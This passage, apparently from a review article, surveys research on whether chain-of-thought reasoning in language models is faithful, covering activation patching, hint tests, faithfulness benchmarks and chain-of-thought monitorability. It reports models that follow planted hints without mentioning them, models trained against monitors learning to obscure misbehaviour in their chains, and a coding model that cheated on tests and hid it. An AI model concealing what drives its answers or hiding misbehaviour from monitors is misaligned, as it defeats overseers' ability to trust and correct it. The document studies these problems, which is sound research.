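They tested 11 models on 20 prompts from StrategyQA. Some of the averages over all layers were:

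| Model | Mean index | Active layers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

The index doesn't rise with model size. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning but scores less than a tenth as much, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's training in reasoning. The highest score belongs to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its specialised subnetworks. The researchers suggest that this design spreads the influence of the reasoning over more layers, but one model is weak evidence. Two other models, Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical results in every column, which suggests a copying error.

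A model with a low index may still have used the reasoning. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, it may have moved the relevant information to other tokens before the patched layer. The control can also hide a real effect, because it may replace words in the question. If patching the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.0 and patching the control tokens lowers it by 2.5, the index is zero, even though patching the reasoning made the answer about seven times less likely.

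The models in this study also didn't write the reasoning themselves. For StrategyQA, the researchers put facts and sub-questions from the dataset into the prompt. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the scaffolded prompt contained only "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The index for TruthfulQA was close to zero. The paper calls this near-total bypass, but there was no reasoning for the model to bypass.

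The GSM8K prompts did contain worked solutions. On 20 of these problems, the conversational model DialoGPT-large had an average index of 0.37, compared with 0.014 on StrategyQA. This fits the evidence that written steps matter more in maths, but scores on the problems ranged from 0 to 0.868. On the highest-scoring problem, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 22 million when it saw only the question. It had so little ability to solve the problem that it may simply have used the result stated in the solution.

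### Iteration heads and parallel pathways

Patching can show where an effect arises without explaining how the model produces it. Several proposed explanations involve attention heads. Each transformer layer has multiple heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight and brings information from those tokens to the current one, mostly from those with the largest weights.

Vivien Cabannes and colleagues described one such mechanism in *Iteration Head* (2024). They trained small transformers to write out the steps of repetitive tasks, such as parity. Some attention heads learned to fetch the next item of the input at each step, so the model could combine it with the result it had just written. In the game with the ball and five cups, an iteration head would fetch the next swap, and later parts of the network would apply it to the last cup number in the chain.

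This is a concrete way that written steps can extend a computation beyond the fixed depth of a forward pass. The evidence is clear because the models were small enough for the researchers to follow the attention weights in detail. But training on such tasks directly rewards this mechanism, and a large model solving a word problem has to decide which operation comes next as well as where to find the numbers.

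In *How to Think Step-by-Step* (2024), Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues examined Llama 2 7B on reasoning problems about invented categories. They found that several attention heads supplied information about the answer in parallel, some drawing it from the question and others from the chain of thought the model had written. The activations mostly reflected associations from training in the first half of the network, then shifted fairly abruptly in the second half to reflect the information in the prompt.

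A model with parallel pathways can take a result from its chain and still have another route to the same answer. Blocking one pathway may then have no visible effect because another still works, which makes patching results harder to interpret. This is the internal version of the OR case, in which either of two written steps is enough. Dutta and colleagues studied one model on artificial problems, so it is uncertain how common parallel pathways are.

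### Do the steps activate related facts?

A chain of thought could also help by putting related words close together. A model that reads "colchicine for acute flares" may connect the drug with gout even if the surrounding argument makes no sense. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, call this local co-occurrence activation. They had one model write a chain, scrambled it in different ways, and gave it to a model that had to answer. In one pairing of models, the scores on 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions were:

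| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% |
| Chain with all words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Chain with three-word groups shuffled | 78.3% |
| Chain with sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Intact chain | 84.2% |

The words provide more than half of the gain even when shuffled, and sentence order adds almost nothing. Keeping groups of three words together recovers (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 63% of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences.

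Simple copying doesn't seem to explain the benefit. On three multiple-choice datasets, removing the sentences that state the answer lowered accuracy by half a point at most. Removing words shared with the right option also had little effect. When the researchers replaced such words with words from a wrong option, the model chose that option only 6% to 8% of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the benefit depends on which information a chain includes as relevant.

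Wang and Wei then used activation patching to find where in the model the three-word groups have their effect. They copied activations from a run with three-word groups into a run with fully shuffled words. Patches in layers 4 to 12 closed most of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model preferred the right answer, while patches in later layers did much less. The second and third words of a group mattered more than the first, as we would expect if a word's activations take in meaning from the words just before it.

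Shuffled words helped more than in the experiment by Ballon and colleagues, where shuffled traces added at most 10.8 points. They shuffled tokens, which also breaks up words, and used different models and longer reasoning traces.

Word associations explain less on hard maths problems. In another pairing, accuracy was 7.3% without a chain, 28.3% with shuffled words and 43.7% with shuffled three-word groups. It reached 79.7% with shuffled sentences, so the sentences didn't need to be in order.

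The order of the steps may still have mattered when the model wrote them. A model writing the chain needs the 8 dozen before it can calculate the 96, but a model reading the finished chain can use the 96 wherever it appears. Wang and Wei deliberately study only the reading. Their results are good evidence about how a finished chain helps a model answer, but they don't show how the model produced the useful facts and numbers in it.

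### When accuracy rises and activity falls

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured accuracy together with how much a model's activations change as it writes. Their measure is the average size of the change from one token to the next:

$$\text{activity} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{l} W_{t,l}\,\lVert h_{t,l} - h_{t-1,l} \rVert$$

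Here h is the list of activations at token t and layer l, and T is the number of tokens. The weight W is larger for layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer below. The researchers call the measure StALT and associate higher values with more internal reasoning.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B received maths problems along with varying amounts of a solution by DeepSeek-R1: none, the first half, all of the reasoning, or all of it plus the answer. Accuracy rose at every stage, and the model wrote much less. Average activity fell with half a solution but returned to near its starting level with a full one.

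However, activity fell among both right and wrong answers as the model got more help. The overall average recovered because there were more right answers, which tend to have higher activity. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the supplied reasoning replaced some of the model's own computation.

The same change in the groups could also produce the fall within each group. Suppose four problems have activity levels of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the model at first solves only the two with the highest levels. Average activity is 9 for right answers and 5 for wrong ones. With help, the model also solves the problem at 6. The averages fall to 8 and 4, although activity hasn't changed on any problem and the overall average is still 7.

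This can't be the whole explanation, because the overall average fell when the model got half a solution. Comparing each problem with and without the half solution would show how much of the fall is real.

Another comparison shows more clearly that accuracy can rise without a rise in activity. When the researchers turned on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, accuracy rose on both the maths problems and GPQA Diamond, but activity rose on the maths problems and fell on GPQA Diamond. They suggest that the longer GPQA chains contain many tokens in which the model recalls facts or compares options, which lowers the average activity per token.

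It is less certain that the measure tracks reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, activity separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78, but counting tokens did equally well. For gpt-oss-20b on the science and engineering questions in MMLU-Pro, the AUC was 0.53, barely above chance. Furuya and Tanimura say their experiments don't isolate a single causal mechanism.

### Less biased heads, the same information

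A scaffold can also change parts of a model without reliably changing its score. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines whether chain-of-thought prompting reduces gender bias. The prompting didn't consistently narrow the gap between stereotypical and other answers on benchmarks.

With the prompt, clusters of attention heads behaved with less bias, but information about gender bias remained throughout the hidden states. The paper concludes that any improvement is superficial. The models also often wrote poor chains of thought, inventing details or avoiding the task.

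If a researcher had looked only at the attention heads, the prompt would have seemed to work. The benchmark results alone would not have shown that it changed anything inside the model. But a model may represent a stereotype in its hidden states without that affecting its answers, and it needs some information about gender to use pronouns correctly. A more direct test of whether this information still affects the answers would be to patch or remove it and then measure their bias.

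### Would larger models work the same way?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current frontier systems. The largest model Chen and colleagues tested had 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest Mehrafarin and colleagues tested had 8 billion. Small models differ enough from each other to make extrapolating to larger ones risky. For example, the mediation index varies among Qwen3 models with no consistent relation to their size.

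The tasks are also short. Testing 150 tokens at 16 layers takes about 2,400 patches. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens for one question, and testing them all at 50 layers would take a million patches, so researchers would have to test a small sample or patch whole passages at once. Long chains often repeat their results too, so if a patch removes the 96 at one token, the model may still get it from another.

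Only the companies that build closed models can patch the models' activations, and even they may need to change the methods. GPT-6 Astra repeats layers, for example, so an experimenter would have to choose which pass through a layer to patch, and the next pass could undo the patch.

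## Does the written reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Outside researchers can't patch a closed model's activations, but they can change its prompt. In a hint test, the experimenter adds a cue that points to a particular answer, then checks whether the model switches to that answer and whether its chain of thought mentions the cue.

### How the hint test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
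2. Ask again with a hint towards a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains mention the hint.

The hint usually points to a wrong option, so that better reasoning is unlikely to explain the change.

Some answers would have changed to that option anyway, because answers vary between runs. The experimenter can estimate how many by repeating the questions without a hint. The results below are invented and cover 200 questions.

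| Second run | Answer moves to the hinted option | Chain mentions the hint | Chain doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Without the hint | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The uncorrected mention rate is 24 / 60 = 40%. But about 10 of the 60 answers would have moved without the hint, so it probably changed only 50. If none of those 10 chains mentions the hint, the corrected rate is

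$$\frac{24}{60 - 10} = 48\%$$

If all 10 mention it, the rate is (24 − 10) / 50 = 28%.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, apply the correction to the silent cases instead. They take the share of all questions on which the model follows the hint without mentioning it and subtract the share on which it picks the same option when given no hint. Here that gives 36/200 − 10/200 = 13 percentage points.

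The correction applies only to the group as a whole, so it can't show which of the 36 chains that don't mention the hint belong to answers that would have changed anyway. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), the test can establish that the answer differed with the hint and that the chain didn't mention the hint, but we can only infer that the model chose its answer first and then wrote a justification.

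The same paper also shows how a hint can raise accuracy. In this test, a Llama model and a Qwen model received hints at the *right* answer to problems they had got wrong. On two sets of maths problems, 185 of the Llama model's chains and 70 of the Qwen model's reached the right answer without mentioning the hint. A benchmark would count each of these as a corrected answer.

### From Turpin to reasoning models

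Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features, such as a suggested answer, to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

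Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

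Both models are now old, and the percentages depend on the set-up. When Young tested DeepSeek-R1 with similar hints, the acknowledgement rate was 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

### Twelve open models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Five kinds of hint added text to the prompt and moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option. A sixth kind reordered the options and rarely worked. Young used two methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. The other searched for key phrases and sent chains that contained none of them to a panel of three models.

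| Hint | What the prompt claims | Answers moved | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
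| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgements, models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to point out rule-breaking. But the pattern depends on the judge. Sycophancy has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate according to one judge and the highest according to the other.

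The search counts any chain with a phrase such as "the professor said", while Claude had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. A chain that cites the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds can count as an acknowledgement in the search but not in Claude's assessment. Most of the sycophancy chains therefore probably mentioned the professor, but many didn't present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

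Claude's rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, though Young considers the rankings stable across the two.

Young's main analysis doesn't subtract answers that would have changed anyway, which matters most for the hints that rarely worked. If 2% of the 5,976 answers for each kind of hint would have changed without it, that's about 120 answers, or 18% of the changes for the consistency hint but only 4% for the unethical one. If none of those 120 chains acknowledged the hint, excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate for the consistency hint from 35.5% to about 44%.

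How often a mention turns up also depends on whether the researcher searches the reasoning or the final response. In a separate keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss the hint in the response. A user who sees only the final response will usually not learn about the hint.

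### When following the hint takes work

Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on GPQA questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag. A complex hint gave a rule for working it out, such as adding the positions of two letters in the alphabet and taking the remainder after dividing by 4.

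With simple hints, every model followed the hint without mentioning it more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always showed the calculation in its chain of thought.

This fits the idea that a model has to write down what it can't compute in a single pass. But Dhoot and colleagues can't rule out that having to reason explicitly about a hint makes models less likely to follow it. Need also can't fully explain what models write, because they usually wrote out the calculation even for hints they could work out without a chain of thought.

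How often a model follows hints also doesn't predict how often it mentions them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle for failing to mention them. GPT-5.5 failed to mention hints most often, though it followed them only moderately often.

Whether a chain counts as "silent" again depends on the judge. In a separate test of OLMo-3 at several stages of training, 76% of the final model's chains labeled silent still named the planted metadata but, according to the judge, didn't attribute the answer to it.

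Dhoot and colleagues didn't ask the models to hide anything. Developers now also report how far a model can alter its written reasoning when told to. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's figure rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Does silence mean that the steps did nothing?

The cookie chain that divides by 12 to reach the answer the teacher expects never mentions the teacher, so it would fail the hint test even though the model takes its answer from the steps.

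In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete chains as unfaithful. A chain compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and a hint can influence the steps without being mentioned in them.

The first experiment ran the usual test on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, with everyday and school-science questions. In about 80% or more of the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, the judge found that the written reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. The next experiment tested whether the chains of thought that left out the hint mattered.

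One test replaced the whole chain with three dots while leaving the hint in the prompt. If the answer changed, the model had needed the chain to reach the hinted answer. With hints that used black squares to mark an option, the answer changed for 58 of 95 silent chains from Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset (61%) and for 47 of 65 from the larger Qwen3-32B on another (72%). But when the hint came from a professor, the answer changed for none of Gemma's 83 silent chains on StrategyQA, so by this test Gemma hadn't needed those chains to reach the hinted answer.

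In another test, the model was trained to forget one reasoning step at a time, then had to answer without a chain. For every type of hint, more than half of Llama 3.2 3B's testable chains contained at least one step that changed the answer when forgotten. This criterion is generous because one such step is enough, and longer chains have more chances to contain one.

The most direct evidence comes from mediation analysis, with the hint as the cause and the chain as the mediator. Let x be the question without the hint, c the chain the model writes for it, and c_h the chain it writes when the hint is present. The indirect effect is

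$$P(\text{hinted answer} \mid x, c_h) - P(\text{hinted answer} \mid x, c)$$

The hint is absent from both prompts, so it can affect the answer only through the text of c_h. With the professor hint, silent chains raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three datasets. Results varied more with other hints and models. For Qwen3-32B, chains written with a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

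This supports the claim that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that doesn't mention the hint. It is weaker evidence that the model used the reasoning, because c_h may state the hinted answer and the model may just copy it, as Garcia's models did with the last line of a chain.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k chains acknowledges the hint. If c of n sampled chains do so, then

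$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Gemma scored close to 0.9 at k = 16 with the professor hint, but the small models' scores barely rose with the other hints. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that many chains that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

However, if a model occasionally acknowledges the hint, the score rises with k. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of doing so, the score at k = 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. With a 0.5% chance, it would be 0.08. Different base rates could therefore produce the same contrast. Also, one chain that mentions the hint doesn't show what happened in the other 15.

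Their judge was also poor at finding acknowledgements. It agreed with human labels on 80% of 100 chains, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which works out to 5 acknowledgements found, 11 missed and 9 false alarms. A judge that always answered "not acknowledged" would have agreed with the humans 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava got similar results when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests using only chains without any words from the hint.

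Zaman and Srivastava's objection holds against anyone who concludes that a chain had no effect on the answer because it doesn't mention the hint. It is less convincing as a defence of the chain's value as an explanation. A short account can reasonably leave out minor influences, but the hint was not minor, because it changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava still consider the hint test a useful measure of what a model reports.

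### Labelling single chains

A user usually has one chain of thought and wants to know whether to trust it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of labelled chains for testing methods of judging this. The chains come from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

Two experts labelled each chain separately, noting their confidence and any steps that seemed unfaithful. They discussed any disagreements or doubts, then checked each other's labels and discarded any chain they still disagreed on. They looked for justification after the fact, such as arguing only for the chosen option, and breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps. Of the 790 chains with right answers, they labelled 185 (23%) unfaithful.

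Shen and colleagues use these signs as a substitute for the model's actual reasoning path, which they acknowledge nobody can observe. But written reasoning can omit a step and still describe the rest accurately. Like step checkers, the experts can't tell the guessing chain from the sound chain.

To compare detectors with the labels, Shen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

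$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when few chains are unfaithful. On GPT-4o-mini's algebra chains, one detector matched 89% of the labels but had a kappa of −0.05.

The experts' final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, though discussing the labels and discarding unresolved cases would have raised it. The detectors did worse, and the table gives the range across the four models.

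| Detector | Logic questions | Algebra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the whole chain | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Language model looks for errors in each step | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Add mistakes and see whether the answer changes | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Stop the chain early and see whether the answer changes | −0.15 to 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.34 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are the best detectors. But the judges have an advantage because they read the same text as the experts, and their prompt describes much the same signs as the experts' instructions. Other tests add mistakes to the reasoning or stop it early to check whether the answer depends on the steps, and the experts couldn't see whether it did. Low agreement between these tests and the experts' labels may mean that the two measure different properties of a chain,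 not that the tests fail.

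## What should a study of a scaffold report besides accuracy?

Checking the steps, editing them, tracking when the answer stops changing and testing what the text discloses all take much more work than marking answers, and these methods can give conflicting results for the same chain. Researchers disagree about how much of this work is needed to support a claim about reasoning.

### The case for judging the steps

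Nwadike and colleagues want claims about reasoning to rest on the validity and faithfulness of the written steps. Their main reason is that a score of 80% can't show a developer what went wrong in the other 20%. They prefer text to internal activations because outsiders can't inspect the activations of most frontier models. Text loses that advantage if a company also keeps the chain of thought private.

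They sort claims into three levels. Level 0 reports only the answers. Level 1 adds the written steps without testing them, which they consider weak evidence. Level 2 also checks the steps, using software where possible. For N chains, where f_j is the share of steps in chain j that pass the check, they propose two scores:

$$\text{step validity rate} = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_N}{N}, \qquad \text{verified solution rate} = \frac{\text{number of chains with } f_j = 1}{N}$$

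The cancelling chain about Beth's cookies has three steps. If the multiplication is the only step that passes, the chain scores 1/3 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

The second measure penalises long chains. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, about 82% of ten-step chains have no errors, but only 36% of fifty-step chains do. A scaffold that makes a model write more steps can therefore lower the verified solution rate without making any step less reliable.

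Besides the editing test, Nwadike and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several limits on chain length. They respond to the objection that chains are often unfaithful by arguing that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than assume it. This is reasonable, but it answers the objection only for studies that measure faithfulness.

### The case for judging the answers

Someone sharing out cookies needs the right number, and anyone with an answer key can check it. Cai and colleagues favour process evaluation, but they acknowledge that scoring answers is simple and objective, and that the scores can be compared across models.

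Process measures are much harder to defend on those grounds. Resampling every step of one long chain can take 15,000 runs. Experts who marked physics solutions often disagreed about where the first error was. Faithfulness has no answer key, and one method of detecting acknowledgements ranked a kind of hint near the bottom while another ranked the same kind at the top.

Two process measures can also give different results for the same training, so whether the training damaged the chains of thought depends on which measure a user cares about. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained models to write shorter chains. Faithfulness, measured by how well a chain matched the model's decisions on related questions, fell in most settings, but the models kept acknowledging influences on their answers, even in much shorter chains.

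A study can also detect faulty processes from answers alone by changing the question. Suppose Beth shares her cookies among 12 people instead of 16. The sound method gives 96 / 12 = 8. The cancelling chain still divides 72 by the 12 cookies in a dozen and gives 6, as does a model that memorised the original answer.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) calls the underlying property adaptivity, meaning that the reasoning changes appropriately when the evidence does. Nwadike and colleagues also want benchmarks to come with software that generates new problems. Such tests need no judge and work on closed models, so they are the best reply to the demand for process measures. But they can't distinguish a model that uses its written steps from one that ignores them and does the same calculation internally.

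### What is the result for?

A company choosing between two scaffolds for a familiar task can mostly rely on accuracy, provided it repeats the runs and counts the answers that each scaffold changes from right to wrong. Accuracy is no longer enough when every scaffold scores close to 100%. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark with an exact worked solution for each problem, found the strongest models hard to tell apart by their answers, though their derivations differed in arithmetic errors and in how closely they followed the worked solution. Its numerical checks can still miss a wrongly stated rule that happens to give the right number.

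Scoring the reasoning and the conclusion separately helps locate a fault. Singh (2026) did this in *Scaffolding the Strategist* for eight economics questions about competing firms. On one question, GPT-5-mini averaged 5.89 out of 10 for reasoning but 3.56 for its conclusion, because it ran the right diagnostic and then classified the result wrongly. A developer would fix that error differently from a bad diagnostic.

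Singh also found that a scaffold's effect could reverse between models. Asking the model to commit to an analytical framework before solving the problem raised GPT-4.1-mini's combined score by 0.21 and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. Asking for principles, then predictions, then a decision lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.40 and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.31. Singh attributes the reversal to GPT-5-mini's built-in reasoning, but the study had only one model of each kind, so any other difference between them could be responsible.

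Predicting performance on new tasks is a harder test for process measures. A good study would score many models on one set of tasks and then fit

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} = a + b \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} + c \times \text{process}_{\text{old}}$$

If c is reliably above zero, the process score adds information the old accuracy didn't contain. The evidence so far is less direct. The Filtered Reasoning Score, for example, had some success at predicting how much a model gains from selecting its most confident chain, which is different from how well it will do on unfamiliar tasks.

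There is better evidence that a chain helps predict what the same response will do next. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, gave a small language model the beginnings of chains written in response to harmful requests. The model's predictions of whether the eventual reply would be safe had a balanced accuracy of 60.5% on one benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on the activations reached 71.4%, so the text held some of the relevant information, but the activations were a better source.

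People who read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour need the text to be informative, though not necessarily complete. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the chain of thought did better than monitors given only a model's actions, which supports using chains as evidence. Treating a chain as a full explanation of an answer requires more, including tests of whether the answer depends on the steps and whether the text leaves out important influences.

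### Tracing a loss to its cause

A scaffold can change a score by altering the question as well as the reasoning. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, shows how to detect when the question has changed. Six models answered safety questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, either directly or through one of three scaffolds. One scaffold offered simple tools and another added a critic. The third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate calls of the model, and combined the results.

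Across 60,112 responses, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of up to two points as negligible, and the 90% intervals for both scaffolds fell entirely within that margin. This kind of test, called an equivalence test, gives better evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant difference does, because a study can get a non-significant result just by being too small.

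Longer reasoning alone couldn't account for the harm map-reduce did. Gringras checked this on 200 questions, using a plain chain-of-thought prompt that kept each question whole. The prompt changed five models' scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same questions.

Logs of the individual calls suggested another cause. Markers of multiple-choice options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts that went into the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for the sub-questions. The calls that did most of the work usually couldn't see the options. Gringras then put the options back and ran 200 bias and truthfulness questions again:

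| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Safe answers, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Dropped options seem to explain most of the loss for three models, less than half for GPT-5.2, and none for Llama 4. These shares are rough, and the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. Gringras also changed the instructions when restoring the options, because the repaired prompts told the model to consider them.

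The averages also hid large differences between models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce barely changed the average score, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

Gringras registered the main plan before collecting data and lists the departures from it, such as a sixth model and a different statistical method. Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding still holds.

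### When a process measure becomes a training target

If developers reward a model for chains that pass a check, the model may learn to pass without gaining the property the check is meant to test. Anwar and colleagues cite work in which a model trained against a monitor kept misbehaving but learned to make the misbehaviour harder to read in its chain. They also report that rewarding a monitor's accuracy directly has given only limited and inconsistent gains.

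Leaving the chain out of the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to give safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking chains too. Such chains can also make safe-looking answers more likely, so training reinforces them. Two changes to training reduced the effect.

There is still a case for rewarding only results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that reinforcement learning searches for the chains most useful for reaching a rewarded answer, so the chains contain thinking that helps. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on checkable answers can make chains more informative to a monitor as a by-product. Very hard training tasks brought almost none of this benefit, and chains were less informative on harder test questions.

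The title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) rejects any general promise of this kind. One of the paper's checks gives a chain to a second model, with or without the question, and tells it to follow the steps exactly and return the answer they lead to. A chain that passes contains enough to reach the answer, but the guessing chain would also pass, and so might any chain that simply states its answer.

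Some results favour rewarding the reasoning process as well as the answer. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. The reward was the average of three scores: whether the answer was right, how much of the evidence the chain covered, and whether it reasoned from the evidence to the explanation. On 11 unseen tasks, accuracy averaged 2.7 points higher than after training on correctness alone, and it was higher for every model on every task.

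Averaging the three scores equally is risky, because a wrong answer with a perfect chain gets 2/3, while a right answer whose chain scores zero gets only 1/3. The higher accuracy suggests that the models didn't exploit this much. Salimi and colleagues had also screened out reward terms that were easy to satisfy with padding or hedging. In the one model whose chains they analysed, five process measures that weren't part of the reward also improved, including how often the chain eliminated rival explanations. But all five measure the text of the chain, so they can't show that the answer depended on it.

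Anwar and colleagues avoid judges during training and reward chains for carrying information about the output. The model writes n chains for a question x. If chain z_i leads to output o_i, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log P(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the output is just "6", with a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 after each of three others. The average is 0.45, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.45) = 0.69. If 6 has a probability of 0.9 after every chain, as it might in a model that guesses first, the reward is zero. But four sound chains would also earn zero, even if the model needed the calculation every time. The reward measures how far the chains differ in what they imply about the output, which is not quite the same as dependence.

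A second term in the training penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

To test the method, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains. On GPQA Diamond, a judge's score for the completeness and readability of its chains fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

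A harder case was a coding model that cheated on tests and hid it. The share of cheating solutions fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, so the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

It is less certain that the training made reasoning more consequential. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' resampling test to find steps that shift the chance of the final answer. On GPQA Diamond, the share of chains with at least one such step rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in the model that had not gone through the shortening. But the average chain also grew from 71 to 115 sentences, giving it more chances to contain one, and the density of such steps fell slightly. In the shortened model, both the share and the density rose, though the intervals overlap. The researchers leave open whether the training is compatible with concise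 reasoning and whether the gains carry over to stronger agents whose chains became uninformative in ordinary training.

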